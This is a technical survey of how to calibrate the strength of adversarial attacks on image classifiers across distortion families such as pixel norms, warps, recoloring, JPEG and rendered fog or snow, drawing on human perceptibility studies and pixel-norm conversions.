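# Calibrating attack strength across different kinds of image distortion

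## Attack families, their budgets, and what equal strength can mean

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "stop sign" or "chow chow". Researchers test how far they can trust a classifier by deliberately distorting pictures until it mislabels them. For example, they can change every pixel slightly, warp the picture, shift its colors, alter its compressed form, or add artificial fog or snow. Each kind of distortion is an attack family, with a budget, ε, that limits how far the distortion may go. Calibration means choosing these budgets so that attacks from different families are equal in some stated respect.

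Attack strengths need to be calibrated when a table lists defenses as rows and attacks as columns. Suppose a defense keeps 50% accuracy under warping and 30% under fog. It may withstand warping better, or the tester may have chosen a mild warp and a thick fog.

### Adversarial examples, and training against them

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Most research on images uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker starts with a picture that the model labels correctly, changes it within the budget, and succeeds if the model then labels it incorrectly.

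Finding such a change is an optimization problem. During training, a classifier has a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, which is to say the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest. The standard way to use the gradient is projected gradient descent (PGD). As Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, describe it, PGD repeats two moves:

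1. Take a step of fixed size in the direction that most increases the loss.
2. If the result lies outside the budget, project it back to an allowed image.

With a budget of 4 brightness levels per pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each step might move every value up or down by one level, following the sign of the gradient. If a value ends up more than 4 levels from where it started, the projection moves it back to 4 levels away. After tens or hundreds of rounds, the changes usually harm the model's predictions far more than random noise of the same size would.

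Adversarial training uses the same attacks as a defense. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on attacked pictures instead of clean ones, and recomputes the attack against the current weights at every step. Formally, it seeks weights θ that minimize the average of max L(f_θ(x′), y), where the maximum is over all images x′ within the budget around x. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) draw a random wrong class and a random distortion size between 0 and ε for each training picture, run a short attack towards that class, and update the weights on the attacked pictures alone. Each update requires ten or more extra passes through the network, so they worked on ImageNet-100, a subset that keeps every tenth class of the large ImageNet collection. Much of the later work on calibration uses the same subset.

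Adversarial training tends to protect a model only against attacks similar to the one used in training. In the ImageNet-100 experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, a model trained against changes with a per-pixel cap kept 55.7% accuracy against that attack but only 4.6% against a warping attack. A model trained on warps scored 65.3% against warps and 2.6% against the per-pixel attack. Real adversaries have no reason to limit themselves to the distortion the defender trained on. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Testers therefore use held-out attacks, which are attacks that the defender's training did not include. But a gentler warp would have given a score higher than 4.6%, so whether the model "fails to generalize" depends in part on who chose the attack's strength and how.

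### What each budget limits

The oldest family directly limits δ, the list of differences in pixel values between the attacked picture and the original. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these differences, three per pixel. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute difference, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences.

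These three norms differ mostly in how the attacker may distribute the budget. An L∞ budget of 4 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 4 levels. An L2 budget of 1200 changes each value by about 3 levels if spread evenly, but the attacker may instead concentrate it to flip about 22 values, roughly seven pixels, from black to white. The largest L1 budget that Kang and colleagues use, 612,000, changes each value by about 4 levels if spread evenly, or flips 800 whole pixels if concentrated.

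None of these norms handles movement well. Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most pictures, a large one in any pixel norm. Spatial attacks therefore limit displacement instead. Chaowei Xiao and colleagues introduced the best-known one, StAdv, in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018). It gives every pixel of the new picture a small arrow pointing to the place in the old picture from which it takes its value, and it optimizes these arrows, together called the flow. The original StAdv adds a penalty for uneven local distortion to the objective, with a weight τ that the user sets, but has no hard budget. Later users added a cap, ε. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, for instance, test StAdv at twenty values of ε and set τ to 0.0025/ε, so the smoothness penalty relaxes as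 the budget grows. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) drops the penalty and limits only the size of the flow. It also reports that StAdv, whatever the value of τ, tends to shuffle neighboring pixels in a few regions where color changes sharply, and bends the shapes of objects less than its name suggests.

Elastic, Kang and colleagues' variant of StAdv, has a simpler budget. It caps every arrow at ε pixels in each direction, then smooths the field of arrows with a Gaussian filter (25 by 25 pixels for a 224-pixel picture) so that neighboring pixels move together. Because the cap applies before the smoothing, and averaging arrows that point different ways shortens them, pixels often move less than ε.

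ReColorAdv optimizes a function that maps old colors to new ones, and ε bounds how far the function may move a color. As Dai and colleagues describe it, the objective has the same structure as StAdv's, with one term for fooling the classifier and another that keeps neighboring pixels changing in a similar way.

The JPEG attack works on the compressed form of the picture. JPEG compression converts the colors, cuts the picture into small patches and expresses each patch as a mixture of wave patterns of different frequencies. The attack runs PGD on the coefficients of that mixture, changing each by at most ε, then rounds them as JPEG does and converts back to pixels.

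Fog, Snow and Gabor each render a texture using a procedure from computer graphics, and the attacker optimizes the procedure's inputs. These are the parameters of the fog algorithm for Fog, the brightness and direction of the snowflakes for Snow, and the orientation and bandwidth of the stripes in Gabor noise for Gabor. In all three attacks, ε sets the size of the resulting distortion but does not change the set of inputs the attacker searches.

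| Attack | What ε limits | Middle budget of Laidlaw and colleagues | Smallest and largest budget of Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest change to any pixel value | 4 | 1 to 32 |
| L2 | root of summed squared changes | 1200 | 150 to 4800 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | not used | 9562.5 to 612,000 |
| StAdv | displacement of pixels | 0.05 | not used |
| Elastic | displacement of pixels, before smoothing | not used | 0.25 to 16 |
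| ReColorAdv | change of the color mapping | 0.06 | not used |
| JPEG | largest change to a frequency coefficient | 0.125 | 0.062 to 2 |
| Fog | size of the rendered fog | not used | 128 to 8192 |
| Snow | size of the rendered snow | not used | 0.0625 to 8 |
| Gabor | size of the rendered noise | not used | 6.25 to 1600 |

All of these budgets are for ImageNet-100. Their numbers can't be compared across attacks that limit different things, such as L∞ 4, L2 1200, StAdv 0.05 and Fog 2048 (the fourth of the six Fog budgets). Fog's number is about forty thousand times StAdv's, but that ratio doesn't measure how much stronger the fog is than the warp. Even attacks that limit the same kind of thing may use different units. StAdv and Elastic both move pixels, yet one study runs StAdv at 0.05 and the other runs Elastic at up to 16 pixels. Laidlaw and colleagues state a scale for their L∞, L2 and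 JPEG budgets but not for StAdv and ReColorAdv, so anyone reusing those two budgets should also use the attack code.

### Pixel scales

Budgets in the pixel norms are easy to misread because papers store pixel values on different scales. Some use whole numbers from 0 to 255 and others use fractions from 0 to 1, and converting from the first scale to the second divides all three norms by 255. An L2 budget of 1200 becomes 1200/255, or about 4.7, and an L∞ budget of 4 becomes 4/255, or about 0.016. Laidlaw and colleagues use both scales. Their ImageNet-100 budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale, while their budgets for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, are on the 0 to 1 scale, with 8/255 for L∞ and 1 for L2.

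Picture size also matters for L1 and L2 budgets, though not for L∞. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 by 32 pixels and has 3,072 values. An L2 budget of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale equals 255 on the 0-to-255 scale, and spreading it evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture moves every value by about 4.6 levels. The ImageNet-100 budget of 4.7 is almost five times as large, but spread the same way it moves each value by only 3.1 levels. The strengths of rendered attacks also depend on picture size, but no formula converts them from one size to another. Dai and colleagues offer Fog at strengths up to 50 for CIFAR-10, while Kang and colleagues start at 128 for ImageNet-100.

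Conversions can also go wrong because networks usually receive standardized pictures, with the average color subtracted and the result divided by the spread. Laidlaw and colleagues apply the attack before standardizing, which keeps ε in pixel units. Attacking the standardized picture puts ε on yet another scale.

### Four meanings of "equally strong"

Budgets for different attack families cannot be numerically equal in any useful sense, so equal strength has to be defined by some other measure. At least four measures could serve, and they suit different questions.

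Attacks can be equally strong in the sense of being equally visible. To calibrate them, researchers can show people the original and attacked images, ask whether the two are the same, and choose budgets at which people notice a difference equally often. A computed image distance such as LPIPS can stand in for the people. Equal visibility is the right notion for testing whether a model reacts to changes of any kind that people don't notice. Laidlaw and colleagues define their target as the set of all changes whose true perceptual distance from the original stays below the threshold of noticing.

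Two attacks can also count as equally strong if they leave images equally recognizable to people. The distortion may be obvious, as long as people still give the image its original label. A dog in heavy fog is still plainly a dog, so a classifier that labels it as something else has made an error that a person would not make. Under this definition, the model should be tested over the whole range of distortion in which people still label the image correctly. Beyond that range the test stops making sense, because the image no longer has a correct label. Kang and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of an unforeseen attack, which must not change the true label as judged by a human.

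A third notion of strength doesn't depend on human judgment and measures how hard an attack is for a model trained against it. Dai and colleagues define the strength of an attack P as the lowest error that any model in the class under study reaches against P. Nobody can compute that minimum, so in practice researchers train models on the attack and use their results, as in Adversarial Training Accuracy (ATA). If a defense scores 20% on a held-out attack, this helps show whether the defense failed to generalize or whether no model gets much above 20%. It doesn't measure how the images look. Two attacks that are equally hard to train against may look as different as a faint shimmer and a blizzard. In the rendered snow of Kang and colleagues, optimization makes the flakes lighter, and this less visible adversarial snow exposes more errors than heavy random snow does.

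Finally, attacks can be equally demanding for the attacker, in money, skill, time, number of tries or risk of getting caught. Security engineers want to know how demanding an attack is, because an adversary with several options will presumably choose the least demanding one. This is also the hardest of the four senses to turn into a budget, since the demands depend on the system under attack and have no natural unit. The stop sign is the classic illustration. Many papers motivate their work with an attacker who adds subtle markings to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a stop sign that has been knocked over. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens. It is among the least demanding attacks, even though it makes an enormous change by any measure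 of visibility.

### Must an attack be invisible?

The choice between these notions turns largely on whether real attackers have to hide, and Gilmer and colleagues made the fullest early case that they mostly do not. They sort attackers by what they are free to do:

- make changes that nobody can detect, to a picture they did not choose;
- make any change to such a picture that preserves its content;
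- submit any input that looks like a genuine one;
- submit any input that carries some required content;
- submit anything at all.

Then they look for real cases of each. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter while preserving the content, but his viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a re-filmed television screen. Spammers build their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by its face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera. They found no compelling case for the undetectable change. Yet nearly every defense paper they surveyed, well over fifty of them, had the attacker alter a random picture from the data within a small pixel norm, and the undetectable change was the closest fit for those rules.

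Gilmer and colleagues grant that a subtle attack is worth more to the attacker than a crude one, because subtlety gives deniability and perhaps a longer run before anyone notices. But they consider it a preference and not a hard limit, since an attacker who cannot succeed invisibly will try something less restrained or start from a different picture. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, adds in a footnote that small-norm research can be worthwhile as basic science whatever its security value. The paper also acknowledges that small norms have a practical merit, because the tester can be confident without asking anyone that the label has not changed.

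Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The strongest defense at the time was a model adversarially trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3 (on the 0 to 1 scale). They attacked it by changing only background pixels, those more than two pixels away from the pen stroke, by any amount. Every digit stayed legible, but the model's accuracy was 0%. The changes were so large in every pixel norm that a budget wide enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits. So for this kind of attack, raising ε is not enough to get from "equally visible" to "equally recognizable", because the set of legible pictures is not shaped like a norm ball.

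The argument dates from 2018, the paper calls its scenarios sketches, and finding no example does not show that none exists. It is still strong enough that anyone who calibrates by visibility alone and then draws conclusions about security should have to justify that choice. Kang and colleagues cite it as their reason for allowing attacks that anyone can see. A study of how human and machine vision differ can match attacks by visibility without further justification.

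### A budget also needs an effort

The budget ε does not fix an attack's strength, although the discussion so far has treated it as if it did. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate the attack space, meaning all the pictures that the budget allows, from the attack procedure, meaning the search through them. A tester measures accuracy only on the pictures that the search finds, and a poor search misses the worst ones.

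The difference can be very large. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked one ImageNet-100 model at a fixed budget, an LPIPS distance of 0.5, using two search algorithms and two ways of projecting back into the budget. The weakest combination left the model with 45.2% accuracy, which makes it look fairly robust. Changing only the projection lowered accuracy to 28.7%. The other algorithm lowered it to 4.2% with the first projection and 2.4% with the second, so the model has almost no robustness at this budget.

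The most obvious measure of an attack's effort is its number of steps. Kang and colleagues train with 10 attack steps for most families and 30 for Elastic, which is harder to optimize, and they test with 200. They repeated the tests with 50 steps and found only minor deviations, which is good evidence that the search had leveled off for their attacks. Anyone who publishes a budget could run this check. It does not rule out that a better algorithm would succeed more often, as the 45.2% and 2.4% figures show. The attack's goal also matters. Reaching one particular wrong class is harder than reaching any wrong class, so accuracies from the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable.

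Weak search has often made defenses look more robust than they are. According to Gilmer and colleagues, by 2018 three papers had re-tested proposed defenses and shown 18 of them to be less robust than first reported. They suggest checking for what they call hardness inversion, where a defense scores higher against an attacker who has strictly more freedom. This means the search has failed somewhere, because the freer attacker could always have copied the more restricted one. So for any attack whose larger budgets include the smaller ones, accuracy should not rise as ε grows.

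Uneven optimization across attack families can distort calibration. PGD on pixel norms has had years of tuning, while the attack on warps or fog in the same table may have had much less. Someone who matches the families by how hard they are for trained models will then find the under-optimized attack too easy and raise its budget. For fog, the larger budget will partly reflect a weak search rather than the distortion itself. Any ε meant for reuse should therefore come with the algorithm, the number of steps, the step size and the attacker's goal.

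## Matching attacks by how visible they are to people

To match attacks by visibility, a tester shows people pairs of original and attacked images at several budgets per attack. The share of pairs that people call different is the attack's perceptibility at that budget. The tester then finds the budget at which each attack reaches the same chosen level of perceptibility.

### A same-or-different experiment

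Laidlaw and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2020 that covered five existing attacks at once. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and showed them pairs of pictures from ImageNet-100. Each trial went like this:

1. One picture of the pair, the original or the attacked one at random, appeared for one second.
2. The screen went blank for 250 milliseconds.
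3. The other picture appeared for one second.
4. The participant answered "same" or "different".

Participants saw two identical pictures in some trials and called 4.1% of those pairs different. Laidlaw and colleagues report about 1,000 judgments for each attack and budget. They also tested PPGD and LPA, two attacks of their own that limit LPIPS distance. The table below covers the other five attacks, and each cell gives the budget followed by its perceptibility.

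| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2: 7% | 4: 11% | 8: 39% |
| L2 | 600: 8% | 1200: 12% | 2400: 51% |
| JPEG | 0.0625: 6% | 0.125: 16% | 0.25: 51% |
| StAdv | 0.025: 8% | 0.05: 17% | 0.1: 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03: 14% | 0.06: 42% | 0.12: 75% |

At the medium budget, people called 11% to 17% of the image pairs different for four of the attacks, but 42% for ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and colleagues describe budgets with the same label as similar in perceptibility, which is roughly true for those four attacks but not for ReColorAdv. The small ReColorAdv budget, at 14%, matches the others' medium budgets much better. Laidlaw and colleagues compare defenses on ImageNet-100 at the medium budgets, so the ReColorAdv column comes from a far more visible attack than the columns beside it.

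### Matching all five attacks at 25%

The same data can give better-matched budgets. Suppose the tester wants every attack at 25% perceptibility. For each attack, 25% lies between two measured budgets, ε₁ with perceptibility p₁ and ε₂ with perceptibility p₂. Since Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the budget at each step, it makes sense to interpolate along a straight line in the logarithm of the budget:

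log ε = log ε₁ + (25% − p₁)/(p₂ − p₁) × (log ε₂ − log ε₁)

For L∞, 25% is halfway between 11% at a budget of 4 and 39% at a budget of 8. Half a doubling is a factor of √2, so the matched budget is 4 × √2, or about 5.7. The results below are calculated from the published percentages and do not appear in the paper by Laidlaw and colleagues.

| Attack | Part of the doubling needed | Budget at 25% | Change from the medium budget |
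|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 14/28 = 0.50 | 5.7 | +41% |
| L2 | 13/39 = 0.33 | 1,510 | +26% |
| JPEG | 9/35 = 0.26 | 0.149 | +20% |
| StAdv | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0.066 | +32% |
| ReColorAdv | 11/28 = 0.39 | 0.039 | −34% |

Four budgets go up and ReColorAdv's goes down by a third. Relative to L∞, the ReColorAdv budget falls by more than half.

Using the logarithm of the budget is also a choice, but it barely affects the match between attacks. A straight line in the budget itself would give 6.0 for L∞, 1,600 for L2, 0.157 for JPEG, 0.070 for StAdv and 0.042 for ReColorAdv. These values keep nearly the same proportions to one another, since each is 5% or 6% higher than with the logarithm.

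### Which threshold?

The 25% threshold is arbitrary, except that it falls within the range of the data for every attack. ReColorAdv's data start at 14% and StAdv's end at 37%, so any shared threshold outside that range requires extrapolation for at least one attack. This rules out 50%, a common choice for a just noticeable difference, because the data for L∞ and StAdv don't reach it.

Even within this range, the threshold changes the ratio between the matched budgets for warps and pixel changes. Raising the threshold from 15% to 35% increases the matched L2 budget from about 1,270 to 1,810, a factor of 1.4. The StAdv budget increases from 0.043 to 0.093, a factor of 2.2, because StAdv's visibility grows more slowly with its budget. A defense that handles warps badly will therefore look worse at the higher threshold. A tester who has data for two thresholds should report both.

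### False alarms and the shape of the curve

People sometimes call identical pictures different, so part of every perceptibility figure has nothing to do with the attack. A simple model separates the two. Suppose people really see the change in a share p of the pairs, and in the rest they answer "different" at the false-alarm rate F. The observed share is then H = p + (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

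p = (H − F)/(1 − F)

With F at 4.1%, the correction lowers perceptibility from 6% to 2% for the small JPEG budget, from 11% to 7% for the medium L∞ budget, and from 42% to 40% for the medium ReColorAdv budget. The reduction is largest for the least visible attacks, so medium ReColorAdv goes from 3.8 times as perceptible as medium L∞ to 5.5 times.

Correcting for false alarms does not change which budgets match, as long as one false-alarm rate applies to all the attacks. A raw 25% becomes a corrected 22% in every row. The correction is needed when different groups of people judged the attacks, or when comparing figures from two experiments, because one group may be readier to answer "different". Its formula treats a false alarm as a blind guess. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgments in psychology, assumes instead that people see a noisy amount of difference and answer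 "different" when it exceeds a personal cutoff. In its simplest form, the theory measures visibility as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve.

Interpolation uses only the two budgets nearest the threshold. A psychometric curve uses all of them. It is an S-shaped function of the budget, for example

P(ε) = F + (1 − F − λ) / (1 + e^(−(ln ε − m)/s))

where m sets where the curve rises, s sets how gradually, and λ is the share of trials in which people miss even an obvious change because they aren't paying attention. The tester fits m and s to the individual answers for each attack and then solves for the budget at the threshold. The S shape sags below a straight line at low perceptibility, so it puts the 25% point later. Running such a curve through the two points on either side of 25%, with λ at zero, raises the L∞ budget from 5.7 to 6.2 and the other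 four by 6% to 11%. Three budgets per attack are barely enough to fit m and s and leave little with which to check the shape. Five or six, most of them on the steep part of the curve, would be a better design.

### How precise are the percentages?

If all 1,000 judgments at one budget were independent, a perceptibility of 25% would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. The true margin is wider for two reasons. First, Laidlaw and colleagues report 14,000 judgments on 2,800 pairs in total, which, spread over seven attacks and three budgets, comes to only about 670 judgments on 130 pairs for each attack at each budget. Second, about five people judged each pair. If one person notices the change in a smooth patch of sky, the next person probably will too, so five judgments on one pair provide less information than one judgment on each of five pairs.

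The usual correction for this is to divide the number of judgments by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of judgments per pair and ρ is the correlation between them. With k = 5 and an assumed ρ of 0.3, 670 judgments count as about 300 independent ones, and the margin grows to almost 5 points. An error of that size would put the matched L∞ budget between 5.0 and 6.4 and the StAdv budget between 0.055 and 0.078. The gap between medium L∞ and medium StAdv, 11% against 17%, is then only about twice its standard error, while ReColorAdv's 42% is much too far from both for this error to explain. Laidlaw and colleagues released the pairs and the answers, so anyone who reuses the budgets can estimate ρ instead of assuming it.

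Judgments also cluster by person, because a suspicious participant says "different" more often across all trials. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) handle both kinds of clustering with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the attack while allowing for differences between people and between images. They asked 346 participants to rate pictures one at a time on a five-point scale from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". Each participant rated 50 original and 50 attacked pictures, for a total of 34,600 ratings. The six attacks tested either recolor a picture or alter it with an image generator, and none produced imperceptible images.

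Much of their protocol screens participants. They had to pass a color-vision test, then identify the modified picture in at least five of six practice pairs, and then pass six hidden attention checks. For one recoloring attack, the team invited 128 people and kept 74. The recruiting platform had already screened out people who said they were color-blind, yet 17 of the 128 failed the color test. In a calibration that includes ReColorAdv, viewers who can't see the color shift would make the attack look subtler than it is and so raise its matched budget.

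Fazlija and colleagues also point out that researchers often mistake the lack of a significant difference between two attacks for evidence that they are equally visible. The test may simply have had too little data. To support a claim of equality, a researcher has to set a margin in advance and show that the difference lies within it. Fazlija and colleagues use a margin of 0.2 rating points, which they chose by drawing repeated subsets of their participants and measuring how much the average rating of the untouched photographs varied. The same simulations led them to recommend about 50 participants per attack. In one of the experiments, the untouched photographs averaged only 0.92 out of a possible 2, so people told to look for tampering are slightly suspicious even of unaltered images. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), the extended abstract that preceded *SCOOTER*, had already reported that few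 papers on such attacks test them on people and that none of those tests give statistically significant results.

### What people see, and what they are asked

Detection rates from one experiment often don't carry over to another. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether single 224-by-224-pixel photographs of birds had been perturbed. People spotted the perturbation more than half the time at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. Laidlaw and colleagues' figures for the same budgets are 11% and 39%. Calibrating to a 25% detection rate would therefore put the L∞ budget between 1/255 and 4/255 using the bird experiment, instead of at 5.7/255 using Laidlaw and colleagues' figures.

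This is surprising because participants in the bird experiment had no original beside the picture to compare it with. But they were better prepared. The instructions showed them a clean picture and a heavily attacked one, then a clean picture and a barely attacked one, so they knew what the noise looked like. Each participant also saw each of ten birds in five versions, one clean and four attacked, and could compare versions across the survey. Since 80% of the pictures were attacked, anyone inclined to answer "perturbed" would usually be right. The false-alarm correction would remove some of the gap, but not the effect of practice.

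Laidlaw and colleagues show the pictures one after the other, with a blank between them. The blank hides the flicker that would otherwise reveal the change, and makes the viewer compare the second picture with a memory of the first. When two pictures are side by side, a viewer can look back and forth as often as time allows. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a side-by-side study in which 26 volunteers gave 780 judgments of face pairs per budget, choosing between "first", "second" and "both images are the same". At a budget of 4/255, they did no better than chance.

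The detection rate for an invisible attack depends on which answers participants can give. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background looked at 20 side-by-side pairs and could answer that the left picture was adversarial, the right one, both or neither. They correctly picked the attacked picture in 4.2% of the pairs for one patch attack and 94.5% for another. If they had been forced to choose left or right, guessing would have given about 50%, so 4% in one design and 50% in the other can both mean that nobody sees the attack.

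Viewing time also affects how visible a distortion is, probably more for some families than for others. A person may notice a color cast over the whole picture at a glance but need several seconds to find a bent edge in one corner. If so, an experiment with one-second views underestimates how visible the warp is relative to the color shift. The right duration depends on the intended observer, who might be a moderator skimming a queue or an analyst examining one file.

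Testers can have people rate how visible an attack is instead of answering yes or no. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants saw each of 100 images for two seconds and then had ten seconds to rate its artifacts from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 meaning conspicuous. Ratings capture faint suspicions that a yes-or-no answer would miss, but the tester still has to choose which average rating counts as equal strength.

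None of these newer studies measures several attack families at several budgets in one experiment. They mostly test whether a particular attack is hard to see, which is a different task from calibration. The older figures from Laidlaw and colleagues suit calibration better because the same protocol was used for all five attacks.

### The same budget can look different

An attack tailors its changes to the model it targets, so changes with the same ε may not be equally visible. Laidlaw and colleagues generated each attack's images against a classifier they had adversarially trained on that attack. This is sensible for calibration, because an attack may need only a small part of its budget to fool an undefended model and more of it to fool a hardened one. But the perceptibility figures then describe images made for those particular classifiers. At the same ε, an attack on a new defense will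 produce different images, whose changes may be easier or harder to see. It would be worth repeating a small part of the human study on images made against two or three of the defenses under test.

Results for cAdv, an attack that recolors parts of a picture, show that the choice of target model can matter. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) measured how often people preferred the attacked image, with 0.5 meaning no preference. As the pixel changes grew, cAdv's score fell from 0.476 to 0.437, which was not a significant drop. Over a comparable increase, the score for an ordinary L∞ attack fell from 0.497 to 0.332. Fazlija and colleagues, however, found that cAdv was one of six attacks whose images people could tell from real photographs. They had deliberately aimed it at an adversarially trained network to force changes larger than the standard pixel budgets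 allow. The two studies also asked people different questions and used different images, so the target model may not explain the whole discrepancy.

Even within one family of distortion, the search algorithm affects how visible an attack is. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that answer questions about pictures, compares four attacks at ε = 16. Ten participants each saw ten images from every attack and had to select the 20 of these 40 that looked most perturbed. They selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. These rates show only relative visibility, because the quota forces them to average 50%, but the ordering is clear. In a separate test with single images, half of them clean, people flagged 42% of the images from the newest attack at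 ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether attacks of a fixed size could fool people. They split 399 participants into separate groups that labeled either clean images, ordinary adversarial images, or images designed to mislead both people and the network. The last two kinds of image were changed by about the same amount, as measured by the pixel norm under study.

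| Images and budget | Clean | Ordinary attack | Attack designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 4% to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the shares of labels that participants got right. For the digits, a member of the team edited the images by hand until they looked like other digits. For the CIFAR-10 images, the two attacks differed mainly in how they used SSIM, a computed measure of structural similarity between images. The ordinary attack aimed for high SSIM with the original image, and the misleading attack aimed for low SSIM.

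Both CIFAR-10 budgets are large. An L∞ of 0.1 is 25.5 levels out of 255, and an L2 of 6 spread evenly moves every value by about 28 levels, so the results provide little evidence about budgets like 4/255. Sharif and colleagues also measured how people labeled the images, not whether they noticed the changes. They doubted that people could usefully answer a direct question about similarity, because two images can be similar in so many ways, and they list using labels instead as a limitation. Their evidence therefore bears more directly on the largest budget that leaves an image recognizable than on the smallest one that people notice. It still shows that a pixel budget alone doesn't guarantee that an image stays recognizable or that the change goes unnoticed.

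### Can a pixel norm replace the experiment?

Human experiments are slow, and a pixel norm that tracked visibility well enough would make them unnecessary. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested all the p-norms at once. The p-norm generalizes L1 and L2. It is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute pixel differences, each raised to the power p. If people judged changes by some p-norm, all barely noticeable changes to a picture should have the same value under that norm.

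Sen and colleagues had participants find the point at which a change became visible. Each participant started from a clean photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time, and submitted the picture when it first looked different. Of the ten kinds of change used for each photograph, eight altered chosen pixels by equal amounts and two followed standard adversarial attacks. In four extra trials the picture became very noisy at step 20, and Sen and colleagues kept only the 42 of 68 participants who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four. Participants could give up if they saw no change even at the maximum of 128 levels, so the threshold in those trials is known only to be higher than 128. Leaving those trials out of an average or a fitted curve would make the change look more visible than it was.

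Two changes to the cat picture each altered the red value of 288 pixels, one at random locations and the other around the eyes. At any given strength, the two changes have the same p-norm for every p, but the median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 levels and the change around the eyes at 37. On the panda, changing all three colors in 96 pixels became noticeable at 31 levels, compared with 57.5 for changing 288 red values. People also noticed a changed square of 101 by 101 pixels on the panda more easily than a change to every pixel, at 6.5 levels on average compared with 9.9. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

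The familiar norms are poor measures of visibility. On the panda, the median just noticeable change had an L1 norm of 8,928 for the scattered colored pixels and 1,068,581 for a simple one-step gradient attack, about 120 times as much. The second figure averages about 4 levels for each of the picture's 268,203 values. In the experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, people called only 11% of pairs different at an L∞ budget of 4. The photographs and the attacks differ, but stepping back and forth through a change probably makes it easier to see than two one-second glimpses do.

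Sen and colleagues ranked the measures by how much each one varied across all the just noticeable images, after dividing by the size of the original picture. The norm with p = 3, which hardly any attack uses, varied least. SSIM and the earth mover's distance (the work needed to rearrange one picture's brightness into the other's) varied more, and plain distances between the last-layer activations of a neural network varied most. But even the 3-norm varied considerably from one kind of change to the next. The ranking is based on three photographs and only on changes to pixel values, with no warps, fog or compression.

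## Using computed image distances in place of people

A computed image distance takes two images and returns a number, so a tester can measure ten thousand attacked images without recruiting anyone. To calibrate attacks, the tester chooses a target distance and finds the budget at which each attack's images are, on average, that distance from their originals. The resulting distortions are equally visible only if the same distance means the same visibility for every attack family.

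### Converting one pixel norm into another

The easiest budgets to compare are those of the pixel norms. If an attack changes each of the d values in a picture by at most ε, the L2 norm of the change has a ceiling:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ √(d × ε²) = ε√d

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388. An L∞ budget of 4 therefore allows changes with an L2 norm of up to about 1,552, reached when every value changes by 4 levels. An L2 budget of 1,552 does not usefully limit the L∞ norm, because it allows some values to change by all 255 levels.

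The human data fit this conversion fairly well. The three L2 budgets that Laidlaw and colleagues tested (600, 1200 and 2400) are each 77% of the ceiling for the L∞ budget in the same column (2, 4 and 8). People noticed the two kinds of change about equally often at the small and medium budgets, but noticed the L2 changes more often at the large budget. Setting the L2 budget at the full ceiling would make it too large. At 25% perceptibility, the matched L∞ budget was 5.7, which converts to an L2 norm of about 2,195, but the L2 budget matched on human answers was only 1,510. One likely reason is that an L2 attacker can concentrate the change in part of the image, which makes it easier to see than the same total change spread thinly.

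So a tester with no human data could set the L2 budget at 70% to 75% of ε√d and probably not be far off, at least for pictures of this size. Published budgets don't always follow this rule. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so ε√d is 1.74 for an L∞ budget of 8/255. Laidlaw and colleagues use an L2 budget of 1, which is 58% of that, so their L2 attack is gentler relative to L∞ on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-100. The largest budgets of Kang and colleagues are further apart. When spread evenly over the image, they change each value by 32 levels for L∞, 12 for L2 and 4 for L1.

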